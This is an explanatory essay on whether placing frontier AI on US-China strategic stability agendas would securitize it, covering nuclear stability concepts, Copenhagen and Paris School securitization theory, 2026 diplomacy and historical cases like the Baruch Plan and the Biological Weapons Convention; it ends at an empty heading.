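# The securitization objection to putting frontier AI on strategic stability agendas

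## The dispute and its two arguments

The securitization objection is an argument against discussing frontier AI in the forums where nuclear powers discuss strategic stability. In the study of international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Critics fear that putting AI on the nuclear powers' agenda would securitize it, so that militaries would take control of it, secrecy would grow, and the United States and China would race harder. Defenders of the talks reply that both governments already treat AI as a security matter, so keeping it off the agenda only leaves the race unmanaged.

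Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. In a paper on international security, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes these models as systems capable of "broad, complex cognitive labor". Their breadth makes the dispute awkward, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons often start from this difference, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

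A security venue is a forum whose purpose is national or international security, such as the UN Security Council or a telephone line between two defence ministries. The dispute mostly concerns strategic stability dialogues, in which officials from rival nuclear powers discuss their forces and how to avoid war. The United States and Russia held three under the Biden administration before the United States broke off the series over the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A wider forum, the P5 process, has brought together the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain since 2010.

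Such meetings can aim for either arms control or confidence-building measures. Arms control limits what states may build, test or deploy, usually with some means of checking compliance. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding but leaves each side free to build what it likes. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classified the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, because it would not restrain innovation, shift the balance of AI power, or involve verification or enforcement.

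### What strategic stability means

In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" has a technical meaning with three parts. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither nuclear power sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines crisis stability as a condition in which neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. It defines arms-race stability as the absence of any reason to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a later crisis.

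This reasoning builds on Thomas Schelling's 1960 idea that the fear of a surprise attack can itself push a state to attack. First-strike stability covers only hardware, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles. Crisis stability requires sound hardware, but panic, bad advice or misread signals can still undermine it. Acton treats crises and arms races as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened government can launch within minutes, raise alert levels within hours or days, and move or build missiles over months or years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took a slower course in 1962, when he decided to send missiles to Cuba. He had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer, and this seems to have contributed to his decision.

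Governments have used the term in this sense in formal documents. In the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), the United States and the Soviet Union promised to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike and settle the relation between offensive and defensive weapons. But diplomats have never used the term only in this sense. Acton cites Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the New START treaty talks, as saying that some use it to mean the absence of incentives to strike first or build up, others the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others peaceful and harmonious relations in general.

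Donald Trump and Xi Jinping used the term in one of its looser senses when they agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" and lists trade deals, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. The list does not cover the two countries' own nuclear arsenals or AI. Clarke (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, gives four layers in Beijing's version: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and a promise of peace. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the two accounts and concluded that Washington wanted economic calm while Beijing wanted political caution, above all over Taiwan, which the American fact sheet does not mention. Davenport (2026), in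 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, took the Chinese phrase to concern politics and economics as much as the military balance.

What it would mean to put AI on the agenda depends on which sense of strategic stability one uses. In the classical sense, AI belongs there only where it could make a nuclear force vulnerable or make a leader fear losing one. Acton already counts conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces, and by the same reasoning an AI system that tracked mobile missile launchers would count too. The delegates would be nuclear and defence officials, who would discuss AI as a possible cause of nuclear war.

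On the looser sense, AI is one topic among many in the relationship. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credit the May summit with helping to bring AI into a strategic dialogue of this sort. In Xinhua's account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi's call for coordination on AI safety risks comes right after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, and just before Taiwan. It is hard to read that as declaring AI a threat to the nation's survival. Two commentators in Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026) argued that if Washington fully accepted China's reading of the formula, it would have to accept limits on "the securitization of competition". The objection is therefore strongest against a classical agenda, and some people who favour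 including AI in strategic stability talks may have the looser kind in mind.

### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries then had no bilateral limit on those forces for the first time in decades, though the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball faulted Trump for rejecting Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked on a new framework. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wanted a new era of arms control that included China, but no such negotiations had begun by December. China and the United States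 had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing dropped those talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Multilateral talks failed as well. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, hold a conference every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear powers as focusing on deterrence, with the United States expanding its missile defences and France planning a larger arsenal.

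At a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Kimball pointed out that the three countries already formally discussed nuclear matters through the P5 process, which had yielded nothing tangible on arms control since 2010. The declaration's four points do not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), though Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

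Some analysts see AI as a way out of this deadlock. Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era for three nuclear rivals at once. But worry about AI has already produced some international cooperation, and the centre proposes that nuclear risk reduction "piggyback" on it. It considers the usual doubts about this approach overstated. AI changes fast, but militaries adopt it slowly, so an agreement would not be outdated within months. Private firms develop much of the technology, and their testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than a secret programme would be. The plan would mainly benefit nuclear diplomacy, and a critic can accept that benefit and still ask how the arrangement would affect AI.

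### A narrow proposal and a wide one

The narrow proposal concerns AI in nuclear command, meaning the systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry launch orders. It produced a first result in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's project on AI and nuclear risk addresses the same subject. It argues that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles by itself, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce one, and that the larger risks lie in how military organisations adopt the technology. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that there is less cause for concern, because armed forces are spending billions on AI without building it into nuclear decisions. Whichever view is right, talks on nuclear command do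 not turn it into a security issue, because it has always been one and soldiers already run it in secret.

The wide proposal covers frontier AI itself: who is training what, how capable it is, and what a decisive lead would mean. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers that the centre commissioned with the research organisation RAND, treats the race toward human-level AI as a problem of stability between great powers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, describes how the United States and China might accept limited monitoring of each other's frontier AI, perhaps with chips that can prove cryptographically how their owner has used them without disclosing the training process. Each side would get some warning of a leap by the other without having to stop its own development.

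The securitization objection targets the wide proposal. Private companies build frontier AI and sell much of it to civilians, so civilian development and use could suffer if the military took control of it. The line between civilian and military AI can blur, since the same general-purpose model may serve both an office worker and a command staff, but a statement about who may launch a missile does not restrict the office worker's use of the model.

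### The objection in four steps

Different writers supply different parts of the objection. Put together, it runs as follows.

(1) Governments that place frontier AI on a strategic stability agenda present it as a matter of national survival.

(2) Issues that governments present in this way pass to militaries and become more secret.

(3) Rivals then race faster.

(4) These harms outweigh what the talks achieve.

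Step 1 is a claim about framing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a version of it about American politicians and AI companies, arguing that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices with several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival". That argument concerns domestic regulation, and putting AI on a diplomatic agenda may not have the same effect. Critics must also argue that when a forum exists to prevent nuclear war, whatever its members discuss there takes on similar stakes. This is plausible for a classical strategic stability dialogue, but much less so for a summit that also covers aircraft orders.

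Step 2 combines two claims, one about military control and one about secrecy, and either could be true without the other. A defence ministry might take the lead on AI and still publish a good deal, while a civilian agency might classify everything. Critics expect military control and secrecy to arrive together because the officials who staff security venues bring their ministries' habits with them. The early nuclear age gives critics some reason to worry about secrecy. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control after 1945 and warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

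Step 3 works through the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. If the Pentagon took over American AI work and stopped publication, Beijing would know that something was going on but not what, and would have reason to plan for the worst. Washington would have the same reason if the Chinese army did the same in China.

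Step 4 weighs the harms of talks against their benefits, and a supporter of talks could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject it. Because this step is a comparison, the objection is also less demanding than it looks. If the most that talks can deliver is a hotline that nobody answers, or another decade like the one the P5 process has had, even modest harms would outweigh the benefits. But even a small cut in the chance of nuclear war would justify a good deal of secrecy.

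Hawkish critics dislike the wide proposal too. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because competition in AI depends on computing power, chip factories and talent. The institute fears that restraint would slow the United States down while China catches up, whereas critics of securitization fear that the talks would speed both countries up.

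### The reply in three steps

(R1) States already treat frontier AI as a security matter.

(R2) Silence in security venues does not undo that.

(R3) Talks make the race safer.

R1 challenges step 1 by arguing that an agenda item cannot make frontier AI a security matter if it already is one. Lonergan cites Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. OpenAI itself ranks AI with cybersecurity and outer space as a domain of geopolitical concern. These statements show that the stakes are high, but not that the military is in charge or that research has become secret. Security treatment comes in degrees, and a government can call AI decisive for national power while leaving private companies to build and sell it. So even if R1 is true, a formal place beside nuclear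 weapons might still push AI further toward security treatment. On this step, the two camps really disagree about how much further it would go.

R2 warns that keeping frontier AI off strategic stability agendas would change nothing, because a military that wants frontier models will go on buying them whether or not diplomats raise the subject. But critics need not propose silence, since governments can discuss AI elsewhere. American officials, for example, proposed the September 2026 incident channel at a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier in a bank's New York offices. Defenders of security talks therefore also have to argue that such civilian channels are not enough on their own.

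Those defenders answer step 4 with R3. The benefit they have in mind is mostly confidence-building, with fewer surprises and someone to call when an AI incident looks like an attack. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Such measures would make the race less dangerous without slowing it, so critics can still object that a race can speed up even as it becomes less likely to end in accidental war. R3 and step 3 may therefore both be true. Anyone who accepts both has to decide whether a misunderstanding between nuclear powers is a greater danger than two governments building ever more capable systems in haste and out of sight.

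## What securitization means and how to recognise it

Step 1 of the objection holds that governments present frontier AI as a matter of national survival when they put it on a strategic stability agenda. Whether that is true depends on what counts as securitization. The scholars who coined the word set a demanding test, and a bland agenda item would probably fail it. Later scholars relaxed the test, and the same item might pass some of their versions.

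Ole Wæver sketched securitization theory in 1989 at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. His *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) developed the central idea, and *Security* (1998), written with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, turned it into a full theory. Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School.

### The Copenhagen School's test

Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do something instead of describing it. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise. In Wæver's view, by calling something a security problem, a minister claims a "special right" to stop it by whatever means are necessary.

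The 1998 book breaks this act into parts, which *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, illustrates with the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, declared that France was "at war" with the virus. Macron was the securitizing actor, the person or body that declares the threat. This is usually a leader or government, but can also be a lobbyist or pressure group. France and its people were the referent object, the thing whose survival the speaker claims is at stake.

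The virus was the existential threat. Wæver defines security problems narrowly, as those that could overturn a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". The audience was the French public and its representatives, whom Macron had to convince. The extraordinary measures were lockdowns and other restrictions that few people would have tolerated in an ordinary year. Sweden's leaders faced the same virus but avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

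The book also distinguishes three conditions an issue can be in. Governments do not deal with a non-politicized issue, and nobody debates it in public. A politicized issue belongs to ordinary policy, so people argue about it and legislators vote on it. With a securitized issue, leaders have gone "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes from the book. A politicized issue can still be deadly, as with faulty aircraft and badly tested medicines, which regulators deal with under ordinary law.

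A speaker who declares an existential threat makes a securitizing move, which becomes securitization once the audience accepts it. In a 2003 definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver require enough agreement "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". By this definition, governments need not take the measures, as long as people would tolerate them. A move is more likely to succeed if the speaker tells a recognisable story of danger and rescue, has the authority to tell it, and points to something people already find menacing, such as tanks at a border.

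Oels (2012) applied a stricter standard to climate change. Oels found no undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures, and concluded that the securitization of the climate had failed in the Copenhagen School's terms. Alarming speeches about AI are easy to find, but they show only that someone tried to securitize it. To show that the attempt succeeded, a critic needs evidence that legislators, officials or voters came to accept steps they would otherwise have refused.

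### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver disputed the common assumption that more security is better. Under both security and insecurity, he argued, people believe they face a security problem, and the only difference is whether they have a response to it. He preferred a third condition, in which people no longer think of the matter as a security problem at all.

Desecuritization is the route to that condition. The 1998 book defines it as moving issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics, and calls it the "optimal long range option". In a later paper, Wæver and Carsten Bagge Laustsen preferred it, other things being equal, because securitization has anti-democratic effects and tends to stimulate "conflict, security dilemmas, and escalation". Steps 2 and 3 of the objection to AI talks are much the same worries applied to AI.

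Wæver applied his preference to the environment, which politicians had begun to describe as a security issue around 1990, and doubted that this description would help. Security thinking grew up around hostile governments trying to impose their will on each other, whereas polluters seldom intend the damage they do. It favours centralised state responses, and Wæver cited Richard Moss's warning that these suit most environmental problems badly. It also encourages people to look for the danger abroad and overlook their own part in it. Wæver thought it more constructive to treat pollution as part of economic policy.

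Wæver's point about intention applies to AI accidents, which are unintended, like oil spills. A government that watches only its rival's laboratories could miss a danger in its own. But the point does not apply to a military that trains a model to find enemy submarines, because that military is acting on purpose.

Wæver's main example of desecuritization, however, is a long negotiation between Cold War rivals. Communist governments in Eastern Europe saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the governments' survival. During the détente of the 1970s, West German leaders reasoned that if they accepted the status quo, those governments would feel less threatened and have fewer excuses for repression. East and West then bargained over which contacts were normal and which were interference. Wæver calls this "negotiated desecuritization" and credits it with softening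 the communist systems, though not with causing the revolutions of 1989.

Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore find a precedent in Wæver. Before détente, both blocs already treated their relations as a security matter, and talks helped to loosen that treatment. The environment was mostly an ordinary political issue, and Wæver saw little to gain from making it a security matter. If frontier AI is already securitized, as those answering the objection claim, détente is the better guide, and talks between rivals might even reverse the securitization. If it is not, critics have good reason to cite his warning about the environment.

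### Audiences, routines and risks

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq found the original theory too mechanical. In 2005 he described securitization as a "situated interactive activity" whose result depends on what the audience already believes, who holds power over whom, and what else is happening at the time. He also distinguished moral support from formal support, since a president may frighten the public and still fail to get the necessary vote from the legislature.

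This makes it important to identify the audience, a problem that *The Audience in Securitization Theory* singles out as underdeveloped in the literature. The possible audiences for a diplomatic agenda include the rival delegation, the legislators who fund defence, officials in other ministries, and AI companies deciding how closely to work with the military. A new item could impress the companies without voters noticing it. China complicates this because its leaders don't need approval from an elected legislature. Baele and Thomson cite Juha Vuori (2008), who argues that the theory can still apply there if scholars adapt their ideas of the audience and of what counts as extraordinary.

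Didier Bigo, the best-known figure in the Paris School, turned attention from speeches to the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. He and Jef Huysmans hold that this work can make something a security issue without anyone declaring an emergency. Croft, in a survey of European security theories, lists theirs as a separate tradition alongside Copenhagen's. Bigo argued in 1998 that European institutions had come to assess and treat immigration as a security threat. Later writers pointed to border fences and to the linking of security databases with other databases. Baele and Thomson include the settings of professional meetings and the creation of specialist institutions among such security practices, which comes close to describing a strategic stability dialogue.

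A third revision separates threats from risks. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry argued that scholars had conflated two ways of handling danger. In Gaan's summary, a threat causes harm directly, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. For example, an incoming missile is a threat, but a badly designed warning system is a risk because it harms nobody until someone acts on a false alarm.

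Corry calls the second approach riskification. Officials who take it do not need to show that anyone's survival is in danger, and they can weigh social and economic concerns alongside security. They rely on precautions and long-term planning, and they do not expect the danger ever to go away. But critics of risk management have argued that it can make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to police their own behaviour.

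### Studies of AI

Corry's distinction is useful for sorting what Americans say about AI. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

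In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20% of the coding and militarization for less than 2%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for about 11% and regulation for about 3%. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attributed the difference mainly to the institutions' mandates. Defence and security bodies wrote about adversaries, while civilian departments tended to write about risks to manage. The researchers had too few texts to tell whether party politics also played a part.

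Two of the 25 texts contained no securitizing language of either kind. One was a 2024 State Department statement on AI from an event about sustainable development. This gives critics some support, since it suggests that the setting and the speaker's job influence the language. But the evidence is thin, because a national security commission would naturally write about national security, and the study did not compare the same officials in two forums.

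The study also measures only language, so a high count for "adversary" may indicate a securitizing move but doesn't show whether Congress or the public accepted it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use examples to reason about the consequences of securitization. They expect competition with a rival to encourage militarization and haste, but they also think a narrow national motive can protect everyone. For instance, if Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find those models harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells advise managing AI as a risk and, in the long run, moving it into ordinary politics.

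In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) proposes a reason why some attempts to securitize AI succeed more easily than others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across many kinds of task. Max divides it into "low-AGI", which companies sell to the public, and "high-AGI", which states develop for military and intelligence purposes. The argument relies on a finding from psychology that people think concretely about what they deal with every day and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers who work with a commercial model know its faults, so they tend to resist claims that it threatens civilisation. Hardly anyone has used a rival's secret military system, so few people can draw on experience to question an alarming account of it.

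According to Max, governments can move commercial AI into the second group more easily when the technology comes close to giving a decisive military advantage, when officials classify the research and so exclude people whose experience would have contradicted the alarm, or when an existing rivalry has prepared the audience to believe the worst. Max's example of a successful attempt is the American decision in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which turned commercial licensing into a national security matter.

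On this reasoning, a nuclear dialogue could make AI either more or less securitized. Diplomats who discuss commercial models alongside secret weapons may blur the difference between them. But officials who meet their counterparts regularly gain some direct experience of them, which might replace guesswork. Max doubts that rival security establishments will have enough direct contact to build trust, and expects cooperation to survive mainly in commercial fields.

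Max proposes a classification but does not test it, and parts of it are open to doubt. Familiarity with AI evidently does not always calm people down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic know commercial models well, yet in 2023 they signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Max's main precedent for cooperation that outlasts rivalry is also out of date. It comes from a 2020 analysis of trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia, and Europe sharply cut its imports of Russian gas after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

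### Four hard cases

The versions of the theory often agree on whether a dramatic event, such as a president declaring war on a virus, counts as securitization, but they disagree about the less dramatic events that make up most AI policy.

| Event | Copenhagen School | Balzacq | Paris School | Corry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader calls AI a race that must be won | A move only if the leader says survival is at stake | Depends on whether legislators and officials accept it | Just talk until agencies change how they work | Closer to a threat, since there is a rival to beat |
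| A foreign ministry adds AI to a nuclear dialogue | Not a move in itself | Depends on the audience and the moment | Securitization if it becomes routine and changes who handles AI | Riskification if the aim is to prevent accidents |
| A safety institute tests models for weapons risks | Ordinary regulation | Depends on who uses the results, and for what | Securitization if security agencies take over the work | Riskification |
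| A scientist warns of extinction | A move, which may well fail | Often wins sympathy without formal support | Little effect by itself | Either, depending on the remedy |

Talk of a race often isn't securitization, even when it sounds like it. Governments also race for export markets. When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, he did not say what would perish if America lost, or ask for emergency powers. A clearer example is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission was proposing an exceptional measure, based on the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, to the body it advises, which had the power to fund it.

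The foreign ministry matters most for step 1. An official who adds a line to an agenda does not declare an emergency or ask for new powers, so step 1, taken literally, does not meet the Copenhagen School's test for securitization. But critics can point out that, according to the 1998 book, speakers no longer need to argue that a danger is urgent once people have long accepted it. In the Netherlands, for example, it is enough to say "dikes". Nuclear weapons are already accepted as a danger in this way, and AI might gain some of that acceptance by association. How much is uncertain, since the Dutch came to fear the sea through centuries of floods.

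Step 1 is much stronger on the Paris School's account, because an agenda item is the sort of routine act Bigo had in mind. In a nuclear dialogue, the person who writes the briefing papers probably works on nuclear weapons. If the meetings continue, specialists in deterrence may come to decide which facts about AI matter. A single session would be weak evidence of securitization. Better evidence would be civilian experts losing their seats, or staff needing a security clearance to read papers that used to be public.

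If critics take this route, however, step 1 becomes a claim about which officials handle AI, rather than how governments present it. In step 2, military control follows from securitization, but on the Paris School's account, a shift of control to security officials is part of securitization itself. Critics therefore cannot cite that shift both as evidence that securitization has happened and as the harm it caused. They would need to show some further damage, such as greater secrecy or worse decisions.

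Under Balzacq's version, the answer for the ministry depends on context. The same agenda item might go unnoticed in a calm year but alarm a legislature the week after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Under Corry's version, the content of the discussion matters more than the forum. Officials are managing a risk when they agree to warn each other about malfunctions, but if they spend the meeting on who is ahead, they have gone back to treating each other as threats.

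Model testing is easier to classify. When an institute checks whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, it looks for a condition that could lead to harm and tries to correct it in advance. Biden's order required some AI developers to report test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that this resembles normal practice in aviation and medicine. The Paris School would still ask who does the testing and who may read the results. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Transferring the work to intelligence officers would satisfy Bigo's test, but the change of name alone would not.

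The scientist's warning comes closest to the Copenhagen School's wording, because extinction is the clearest case of an existential threat. The referent object is humanity rather than a state, so the warning is an attempt at macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based, partly because it lists AI alongside nuclear war. They classify statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, as risk-based, because these combine a similar warning with proposals for research and regulation.

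The first of those classifications is open to question. The 2023 statement is one sentence that calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction" and names no enemy or emergency power. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly advanced risk management. If AI follows the same path, warnings of extinction could lead to testing rules and reporting requirements instead of emergency measures.

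### Whether the danger is real

A common complaint about securitization theory is that it gives no way to tell a real threat from an invented one. If an AI system could actually disable a nuclear force, how ministers talk about it seems secondary.

Wæver would accept the description but deny that it is a fault. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes his later view that being a security issue is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". Security officials can be the wrong people to handle a real danger. Wæver, for example, took environmental damage seriously but argued against securitizing it. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* describes the theory's original advice as treating the environment as the environment and religion as religion, each with the methods of its own field. For AI, that would mean leaving much of the work to engineers and civilian regulators,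 even if the danger were grave.

This answers the complaint, but it also limits what critics can conclude from the theory. Step 4 is the claim that the harms of talks outweigh their benefits, which nobody can judge without estimating how likely AI is to set off a nuclear crisis. That estimate has to come from people who study AI systems and nuclear forces, and scholars of speech acts have no special insight into it. If the danger is large and ordinary politics moves too slowly, refusing emergency measures could be the worse mistake.

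Nyman's *What is the value of security?* describes a debate among security scholars over whether security is a good at all, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitization is morally right. A critic of AI talks therefore has to show not only that the talks would securitize AI, but also that ordinary politics would handle this danger better.

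## Whether the nation or humanity is being protected

Much of the objection depends on whose survival a government claims to be protecting. If officials say that AI endangers the nation, they usually mean that a rival might get it first, and the obvious remedy is to develop it faster. If they say that AI endangers humanity, they imply that the rival is in the same danger, and developing it faster may make things worse. Step 1 of the objection mentions only national survival, so the objection may not apply to warnings about the whole species.

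### Threats larger than a state

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, noted that their theory had mostly dealt with the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups see each other as friends or enemies. They used "macrosecuritization" for securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity, a civilisation or a political creed.

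Buzan and Wæver's leading example was the Cold War. Each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that it thought right for everyone, and this struggle took priority over smaller ones. Greece and Turkey, for instance, joined the same alliance in 1952 despite generations of enmity. Buzan and Wæver call a set of rivalries linked in this way a security constellation.

Rivals do not always cooperate when the referent object, the thing being protected, is larger than the nation, as the Cold War shows. Buzan and Wæver distinguish beliefs that claim to be good for everyone, such as liberalism and communism, from physical dangers to everyone, such as nuclear war. A politician who wants AI to serve "the free world" is thinking beyond the nation but still has an opponent in mind. Only a shared physical danger gives the two governments a reason to work together.

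### Sears's thesis and his ten cases

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, spent his career studying threats to humanity as a whole. In *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020), he proposed a security policy centered on humanity's survival. In his University of Toronto dissertation, he examined why states so often fail to act against such threats, according to the abstract reproduced on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

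Sears argues that because no world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, the great powers decide between them whether anyone does. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger: that the technology threatens humanity and states must restrain themselves together, or that a rival threatens the nation and the state must arm itself. According to Sears, states fail to deal with the common danger when the national account prevails and "fear of 'the Other'" outweighs fear of the threat itself. He names three conditions that influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of interested groups inside each country, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat.

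Gideon Futerman, who has written about existential risk and summarised the dissertation, lists ten cases in it. They cover six subjects.

| Subject | Cases | Full or partial successes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy; proliferation; nuclear winter; prohibition | Proliferation; nuclear winter |
| Biological weapons | Biological weapons | Biological weapons |
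| Ozone layer | The ozone hole | The ozone hole |
| Climate | Global warming; the climate emergency | None |
| Nature | Biodiversity loss | None |
| AI | Artificial intelligence | None |

Futerman does not say which of the four successes were complete. Ozone is the strongest candidate, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Non-proliferation is clearly only a partial success, because nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, worried leaders in the 1980s, but it is hard to separate its influence from that of the end of the Cold War.

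### A failure: atomic energy

In March 1946 a committee led by the American diplomat Dean Acheson proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national plants, since a reactor for power can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any country that built or seized one would reveal that it was breaking the rules.

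Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that June and told the delegates they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) quotes. Baruch added that violators should face punishment and that no country should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls.

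Both plans put the steps in an order that left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while America was still armed, whereas Gromyko's required America to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

In Sears's terms, the national account defeated the humanity-centred one. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal paper that builds on Sears, adds that President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. At the time, people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most of them accepted that it did, armies and alliances depended on it, which made it hard to give up.

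The Baruch Plan also shows how hard it is to tell the two accounts apart. Few diplomats have spoken about humanity's survival as starkly as Baruch did, and an analyst who looked only at his speech would have expected the plan to succeed. But the plan preserved the American nuclear monopoly until the last stage.

### A success: biological weapons

In 1968 Britain suggested that negotiators in Geneva deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies were less willing to give up. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, saying mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint ban in 1971, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention the next year. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons, and its preamble says the parties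 acted "for the sake of all mankind".

The national and humanity-centred accounts both favoured Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, although it looks like a case where the humanity-centred account won. Sears made it one of the three cases he studied most closely. American officials thought the weapons slow and unreliable on the battlefield, so Nixon gave up little that American generals wanted. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped poorer countries catch up.

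The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. Concern for humanity produced a treaty but did not make one of its main sponsors obey it. An AI treaty could face the same problem, since a data centre training a dangerous model may be no easier to recognise from outside than a laboratory growing anthrax.

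### "Situational Awareness"

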